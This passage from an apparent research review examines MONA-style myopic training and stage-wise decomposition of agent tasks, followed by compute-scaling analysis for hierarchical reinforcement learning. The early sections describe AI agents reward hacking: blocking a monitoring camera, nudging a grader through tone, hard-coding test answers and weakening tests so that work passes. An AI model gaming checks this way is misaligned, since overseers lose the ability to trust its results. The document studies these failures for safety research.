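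In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the calculated approval with a learned one. One small classifier predicts the probability that a step belongs to intended behaviour, and another predicts the probability that it belongs to the exploit. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

| Training | Intended behaviour | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 7.7% | 91.5% |
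| MONA with perfect approval, original data | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 11.9% | 0% |

The first two rows come from reanalyzing data the original team released, so they do not independently replicate the neural-network training. Heath did rerun the simpler version, which computes values for the grid directly. The learned-approval run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that rarely pushes a box into a hole also has little chance to block a camera. The result therefore doesn't show whether learned approval keeps MONA safe. The second classifier also has to learn what the exploit looks like, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer does not need to know this.

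### How the final result gets back in

The ordinary agents also received step rewards, so step rewards alone did not prevent the exploits. Their training also passed later rewards back to earlier steps, as most training with step rewards does. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that developers often combine step rewards with outcome rewards. For example, *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) rewards each step with the final outcome plus the average of several judgments, and the judge sees what happened after the action. Every step that helps set up a successful exploit therefore receives some of the reward for it.

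The final result can also enter through the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried having a frozen model finish the task and using its score as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality without any explicit mention of it. They expect safety to decline as approval depends more on results:

| Source of the approval | What it can still reward | Evidence |
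|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be | Steps that only look useful | No multi-step exploit in the main tests |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | Exploits that the predictor foresees and the overseer does not understand | Argument |
| The overseer or a frozen model finishes the task | Steps that nudge whoever finishes it into completing an exploit | The exploit returned in the loan task |
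| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any exploit that works in the simulator | Argument |
| The agent finishes the real task | Everything that ordinary training rewards | Equivalent to ordinary training |

Choosing between trained models can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains ten agents with MONA, each has a 5% chance of picking up an exploit by accident, and the exploit always gives the best final score. If the developer keeps the agent with the best score, the chance that it uses the exploit is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Choosing once among ten agents applies far less pressure than thousands of training updates, and the developer could choose by approval or hidden tests instead. This objection is also theoretical, since Farquhar and colleagues did not tune their settings to maximise any particular score.

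Steps that each look harmless can also add up to a harmful result. MONA does not reward an agent for combining steps this way, but an overseer who judges each step alone may approve them all.

### How long is a step?

MONA does not prevent exploits that fit inside one step. In the programming environment, for instance, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such exploits are easier to detect if each step is short enough for the overseer to judge and too short for the agent to do unacceptable damage.

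Training subtasks separately also prevents rewards in one subtask from reinforcing actions in earlier ones, but each subtask is a long step by this standard. In the database job, an agent trained on a stage of forty turns has no incentive to prepare an exploit for the next stage. It can still spend ten turns weakening the current stage's tests and the other thirty benefiting from the weaker tests. Shorter steps would leave less room for this, but they would require more approvals, and each approval would require more foresight.

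A developer can also let the agent optimise over a fixed number of steps. In Camera Dropbox, the agent could safely optimise over more steps when it needed more boxes to block the camera. But for a real task, nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest exploit takes.

### Can an agent pursue an exploit without an incentive?

Removing the reward for an exploit doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid it. A first step might look good to the overseer for other reasons and happen to make the exploit possible. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for exploits, because long strategies that only appear to succeed are hard to find by accident.

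The agent might also have goals of its own. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* argues that an agent has to predict the future to predict what an overseer will approve, and that caring about the future would usually help it earn approval. Training could then strengthen long-term goals, which the agent might later pursue when they conflict with the overseer's wishes. This argument assumes a particular design for future AI, and the MONA experiments did not test it. The article still accepts that the method solves the narrower problem, in which training rewards an agent for gaining power or resources through a series of real actions.

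## Does decomposition change how training compute grows with task length?

Developers train on parts mainly because they expect it to save compute. For the ten-stage database job, the simplest calculation gives a saving of a hundredfold or more, and a larger saving for longer jobs. The actual saving depends on how reliable the agent already is, whether the stages repeat, and how much work it takes to prepare and combine them.

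### Counting stage attempts

An agent that completes each stage of a ten-stage job half the time completes the whole job once in 1,024 rollouts on average. If failures go unnoticed, every rollout runs through all ten stages, and one success takes 10,240 stage attempts. If a failed stage ends the rollout, the average rollout contains about two attempts, and one success takes 2,046. An agent that practises each stage separately needs an average of two attempts per stage, or 20 in all, to succeed once at every stage.

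More generally, let p be the chance of completing each stage and k the number of stages. If a failed stage ends the rollout, one success at the whole job takes (p^(−k) − 1)/(1 − p) stage attempts on average. Practising the stages separately takes an average of k/p attempts to get one success at each.

| Stages | Whole job, 50% per stage | Whole job, 90% per stage | Whole job, 99% per stage | Stages alone, 50% each |
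|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,046 | 19 | 11 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.1 million | 72 | 22 | 40 |
| 50 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1,930 | 65 | 100 |

If an agent succeeds at each stage 50% of the time, going from ten stages to twenty multiplies the number of stage attempts needed to complete the whole task once by about a thousand. If it practises each stage separately, the number only doubles. At a 99% success rate, completing a fifty-stage task takes 65 stage attempts, compared with 51 to succeed once at each stage separately. Decomposition therefore saves the most compute when the agent is weak and the task is long.

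GRPO needs a group of attempts with mixed results to make a useful update, so a single success is not enough. With groups of eight, training on the whole job takes about 2,053 stage attempts to produce one such group. Training each stage separately takes about 81 attempts in total to produce one for every stage. The saving on the ten-stage job is therefore a factor of about 25, down from 102 when counting single successes.

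### What the count leaves out

To practise stage ten alone, the agent needs a job in which the first nine stages are complete. Getting there by restarting from stage one after every failure takes 1,022 stage attempts, about half as many as completing all ten stages. The trainer can avoid this by saving the state of the environment whenever the agent completes a stage, and starting the next stage from there. One saved state per stage would give the agent too little variety, but collecting 100 per stage would take only about 200 attempts at each, and those attempts also serve as training. Training compute still grows in proportion to the number of stages. A trainer can save and restore a test database this way, but not a live website or a conversation with a customer.

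Each stage also needs its own test. Running a test usually takes little compute compared with forty turns of an agent, but someone has to write it, and longer jobs need more accurate tests. If one in twenty stages that pass is faulty, only 60% of ten-stage jobs that pass every test have no faulty stages. For fifty-stage jobs, the figure is under 8%.

High reliability also takes a lot of training compute. For the whole job to succeed 90% of the time, each of ten stages must succeed about 99% of the time, and each of a hundred stages about 99.9%. GRPO still needs some failures to learn from, and at these success rates they are rare. It takes about 950 stage attempts to see one failure at every stage of a ten-stage job and about 95,000 for a hundred-stage job, so a job ten times as long needs a hundred times as many attempts. Whole-job rollouts in which the agent attempts every stage would need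 about the same number, so splitting the job no longer saves attempts late in training.

### Adding some training on the whole job

The count is also correct only if stages trained separately work together, and the experiments on combining skills give good reason to doubt that they will. Training on whole jobs takes far fewer attempts once the agent is good at the parts. Suppose 200 attempts at each stage raise the agent's success rate on that stage from 50% to 90%, and the trainer then adds 100 rollouts of the whole job. If a rollout ends when a stage fails, these rollouts take about 650 more stage attempts and produce about 35 successes. That makes about 2,650 stage attempts in total, a quarter of them on the whole job. The original agent would have needed about 71,000 stage attempts to complete the whole job 35 times.

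With fifty stages, the same mixture works less well. At 90% reliability per stage, 35 successes at the whole job would take about 67,000 stage attempts, far more than the 10,000 the agent spent on separate practice. The number of attempts still grows exponentially with the number of stages, but more slowly than before. The trainer would have to make each stage more reliable before moving to the whole job, or lengthen the practice gradually.

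With gradual lengthening, the agent could practise single stages until it completes 71% of them, at which point it would complete about half of all pairs. It would then practise pairs until it completes 71% of those, move on to groups of four, and so on. When it starts on a new length, one success at each segment takes two attempts on average. For a 16-stage job, that is 32 stage attempts at each of five lengths, or 160 in all, compared with 131,070 for one success on the undivided job. The count grows roughly in proportion to k log k for a job of k stages. It leaves out the practice that raises each success rate from 50% to 71%, which may take more compute as the segments get longer.

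### The gap between rewards

*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) proves a formal counterpart of the ten-stage calculation. It considers tasks of T steps with A possible actions at each step, in which one correct sequence of actions earns a reward every H steps. For any learning algorithm, there is a task of this kind that requires at least

T × ⌊T/H⌋ × (⌈A^H/2⌉ − 1)

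samples, where the brackets round down and up respectively. With two actions and a reward every five steps, the bound is 300 for a task of ten steps and 1,200 for a task of twenty. If the only reward comes at the end, it is 5,110 for ten steps and about 10.5 million for twenty.

Training compute thus grows exponentially with the gap between rewards, but only quadratically with task length if the gap stays fixed. Rewarding each stage achieves this quadratic growth even if one agent always starts at stage one, because it can learn the early stages first and then reach the later ones. The bound describes a worst case in which the agent can only search by trial and error, whereas a pretrained language model starts with much better guesses.

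### When a hierarchy needs less experience

Frequent rewards are not the only possible source of savings. Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks that divide into parts, some of which are copies of each other. They measured regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors, an earlier bound for a method without a hierarchy is proportional to

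H^(3/2) × |S| × √(|A|N)

where H is the length of an episode, |S| the number of states, |A| the number of actions and N the number of episodes. With the hierarchy, M√K replaces |S|. M is the number of states in the largest part, and K is the number of different kinds of part.

Suppose a robot cleans a building with 100 floors of 50 states each. If all the floors are alike, M√K is 50 instead of 5,000, so the bound on regret is 100 times smaller. If every floor is different, M√K is 500, and the bound is still 10 times smaller, because the agent does not have to learn that each move either keeps it on its current floor or takes it to an exit. The number of episodes needed to bring the average loss per episode below a given level falls by the square of these factors.

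Both bounds depend on episode length in the same way. The hierarchy helps with long tasks when the extra length comes from repeating familiar parts, which adds states but no new kinds of part. Converting fifty similar tables might meet this condition, but a database job with ten different stages would not. Wen and colleagues also assume that the agent already knows how the task divides and which parts are alike.

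The saving may also be a constant factor. Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a manager and a worker that learn at the same time. Without a hierarchy, the minimum number of episodes is proportional to |S||A|H². With one, it depends on whichever level is harder to learn:

- for the worker, its states × subgoals × actions × the square of its time limit
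- for the manager, its states × subgoals × the square of its time limit

An example is a maze of 1,024 rooms, each with 25 squares and four exits. The worker gets ten steps to leave a room, and the manager can choose an exit up to 64 times. The worker's product is 40,000 and the manager's is 16.8 million. A single agent without a hierarchy has a product of 42 billion, 2,500 times the manager's. With four times as many rooms and twice the manager's time limit, the manager's product and the single agent's both grow by a factor of 16, so the ratio stays at 2,500. In this range, the hierarchy reduces training compute but doesn't change how fast it grows.

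Robert and colleagues tested a simple hierarchical learner on mazes of 4 to 1,024 rooms. It learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning in large mazes, but hardly any faster in mazes of 4 or 16 rooms. Some decompositions don't help, because if a manager's only possible instruction is "reach the final goal", the worker still has to solve the whole problem.

In *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) argue that the manager's part of this bound does not always apply. If an agent knows how rooms connect and learns how movement works inside them, it can calculate what happens between rooms without separate trial and error. For tasks with sparse rewards, their bound for a hierarchical algorithm depends on the number of rooms only through the length of the episodes. The corresponding bound without a hierarchy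 is larger by a factor equal to the number of rooms.

They also measured the growth in mazes with 4 to 324 rooms of nine squares each. The number of episodes the hierarchical algorithm needed to certify a good policy grew with the square root of the number of rooms, so four times as many rooms required about twice as many episodes. The algorithm without a hierarchy needed at least four times as many episodes for the same increase in rooms, and became too slow to run at 121 rooms. Episodes also get longer in larger mazes, so the number of single steps grew about fourfold with the hierarchy and at least eightfold without it. In the smallest mazes, the hierarchical algorithm took longer than the other to certify its policy. The results come from three runs per setting.

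This does change the rate of growth, but it requires strong conditions. All rooms must follow the same rules of movement, and an almost perfect solution to a subtask must have nearly the same consequences as a perfect one. A room with one exit worth 1 and another worth 0.99 breaks the second condition, because a policy that takes the 0.99 exit scores almost perfectly but ends in a different place from the best policy. In every example Jonsson and colleagues know of that meets their conditions, the best policy for a subtask always ends in a single state. Dietterich found with MAXQ that the conflict between the subtask and the whole task disappears in that case anyway.

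### When a hierarchy needs more

A poorly chosen set of skills can make learning slower. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an upper level that chooses among skills lasting n steps each. On very long tasks, its formulas imply that the upper level needs about |Ω|/(|A|n³) times as many samples as an agent without a hierarchy, where |Ω| is the number of skills and |A| the number of single actions. With four actions and four skills of five steps each, the upper level needs 1/125 as many samples. If the skills cover every possible sequence of five actions, there are 1,024 of them, and the upper level needs about twice as many samples as the agent without a hierarchy. If they cover every possible sequence of ten actions, it needs about 260 times as many.

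The amount of training also depends on which subtasks the trainer includes. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (2025) compares a method that trains on all n subgoals it can find with one that trains only on those the final goal depends on. The training required grows at least with n² for the first method and at most with (log n)² for the second, if the final goal depends on few of the subgoals. In the database job, the shop needs all ten stages, so the trainer cannot leave any out.

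Even useful options can permanently lower an agent's reward. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) cites a result by Fruit and Lazaric that splits an agent's regret into two parts. The first is the regret from learning to choose among the options, which is usually smaller than for single actions because there are fewer choices to make. The second is the gap per step between the best policy overall and the best policy that uses the options, multiplied by the number of steps. If that gap is 0.01 points, the agent loses 10,000 points over a million steps, however quickly it learned.

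*Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs extreme cases in which using a hierarchy helps or hurts. On one family of tasks, an agent without the hierarchy has regret that grows exponentially with the length of a subtask, while an agent that knows the hierarchy avoids this. On other tasks that seem to fit the hierarchy, an agent that relies on it remains worse than the best policy by an amount proportional to the length of the task.

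### How much of the benefit is exploration?

These analyses compare algorithms under ideal conditions. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) examined why hierarchies helped in practice, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze or push a block. Hierarchical methods such as HIRO did well after 10 million steps, while standard agents made almost no progress.

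They trained a standard agent alongside a hierarchical one to separate hierarchy's effect on learning from its effect on exploration. The standard agent chose single actions and had no manager, and 30% of its training data came from the hierarchical agent's experience. If hierarchy made the task itself easier to learn, the standard agent should have fallen behind. It did about as well on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, provided that its value estimates used rewards summed over several steps. Most of the hierarchical agent's advantage therefore came from the experience it collected.

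The standard agent still depended on a hierarchical one for that experience, so Nachum and colleagues also tried two ways of exploring without a hierarchy. One switched at random between an agent that pursued the task's reward and an agent that walked to randomly chosen places. The other switched among five agents that all pursued the reward. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Keeping the same agent in control for several steps usually worked much better than switching at every step, because it kept the movement going in one direction.

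For the database job, this suggests that a fair comparison should give the undivided agent some help with exploration, such as starting some rollouts from saved states. Otherwise the trainer may credit the hierarchy with a reduction in compute that a simpler change would also achieve. It is uncertain how far the result applies to language models, because a robot that starts with random joint movements has to discover walking, whereas a language model has already learned roughly what a migration script looks like. Nachum and colleagues also did not test whether the hierarchies helped on new tasks.

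### What one rollout costs

Counting stage attempts treats them all as equally expensive. For a system with subagents, Zhang estimates the cost of a rollout as

C ≈ Σ (Lᵢ·c_tok + Tᵢ·c_tool) + C_orch

The sum runs over the subagents. Subagent i uses Lᵢ tokens and makes Tᵢ tool calls, and C_orch is the orchestrator's overhead for planning and combining the results. Zhang defines c_tok as the compute per token but c_tool as the delay per tool call, so anyone who uses the formula has to convert both to a common unit or keep them separate.

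Suppose ten subagents each generate 20,000 tokens and make 40 tool calls, and the orchestrator generates 30,000 tokens. Each rollout then takes 230,000 tokens and 400 calls. GRPO with groups of eight runs eight rollouts per task, so a single task takes 1.84 million tokens and 3,200 calls before any update. Freezing the subagents doesn't reduce these numbers, because they still run in every rollout. Training a stage alone reduces them because each rollout contains only one subagent's work and no orchestration.

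Moonshot reports a limit of 4,000 steps for its K2.6 swarm, so a group of eight rollouts at that limit would take 32,000 steps. Zhang notes that the 4,000 is already the total across subagents, so multiplying it by the number of subagents would count the same work many times. Most published research on training such systems uses rollouts of only 10 to 100 steps.

Methods that compare alternative decisions need still more rollouts. For each task, Liu and colleagues' orchestrator E³-Orch first makes B complete attempts, then generates up to B × N × E new branches, where N is the number of branches per attempt in each round and E is the number of rounds. With four attempts, two branches and two rounds, that is up to 16 branches in addition to the original four attempts. A branch that starts at an early decision has to repeat the work that comes after it, and this work grows with the length of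 the task.

### Elapsed time and total compute

In the example with ten subagents, suppose each model generates 50 tokens per second and each tool call takes five seconds. Each subagent then works for ten minutes, and so does the orchestrator. If the subagents run in parallel, the rollout takes 20 minutes. One agent doing the same work in sequence would take 100 minutes but generate only 200,000 tokens, since it needs no orchestrator. Delegation therefore cuts elapsed time by 80% but generates 15% more tokens. Critical steps and the time savings Moonshot reports for its swarm concern only elapsed time.

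Total compute also depends on how much text the models read. If ten subagents all need the same 10,000-token description of the shop, they read 100,000 tokens where one agent would read 10,000. But a single agent builds up a longer history. If every turn adds 500 tokens and the model rereads the whole history each time, one agent reads about 40 million tokens over 400 turns, while ten subagents with 40 turns each read about 4 million in total. The difference is smaller in systems that store the processed history, because they avoid most of this rereading. Parallel subagents can therefore raise or lower total compute, depending on how much work they duplicate and how much history they avoid.

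Shorter rollouts do not necessarily shorten training either. A training program runs many rollouts at once, and if they keep all the processors busy, training gets faster only when the total work shrinks. Faster rollouts help when processors would otherwise sit idle until the slowest one finishes. Zhang describes two systems that reduce this waiting. MarsRL runs different stages of different rollouts at the same time, and Agent Lightning collects rollouts separately from the updates, so that neither has to wait for the other. Both can save time without changing how many tokens a rollout needs.

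### Measuring the growth directly

Robert and colleagues and Jonsson and colleagues made measured comparisons in mazes at many task lengths, but only for agents that learn a small grid from scratch. Fu and colleagues tested language models on synthetic mathematics problems of two lengths. Segment rewards outperformed an outcome reward only on the longer problems, but two lengths are too few to show whether compute grows exponentially or more slowly. The experiment also rewarded segments of complete attempts instead of training them separately. Zhang warns that results from short rollouts may overstate how well credit assignment works over thousands of steps, but does not estimate how quickly it gets worse.

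A direct test would need a family of jobs with, say, 5, 10, 20 and 40 stages of similar difficulty, and a reliable test of each finished job. Starting from the same language model, the experimenters would train four versions at every length:

- on whole jobs with an outcome reward
- on whole jobs with stage rewards
- on whole jobs with an outcome reward, but with some rollouts starting from saved states
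- on separate stages, followed by a short period on whole jobs

They would measure how much training compute each version needs before it can complete half of a set of new jobs. The total would have to include failed rollouts, the preparation of starting states, the graders and any orchestrator. If compute grows as a power of job length, each doubling of length multiplies compute by roughly the same factor, such as four. If it grows exponentially, the factor rises with each doubling. If a version runs out of budget before completing half the jobs, they would record the compute it used as a lower limit.

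The experimenters should repeat this with two kinds of task, one that repeats a few stages and one in which every stage is different. Wen and colleagues' analysis predicts a much larger saving when stages repeat. The experimenters should also vary how strongly each stage depends on the results of earlier ones, because training stages separately prepares an agent least for tasks whose stages depend on each other. The version with saved states would show how much of any saving comes from easier exploration and how much from training the stages separately.
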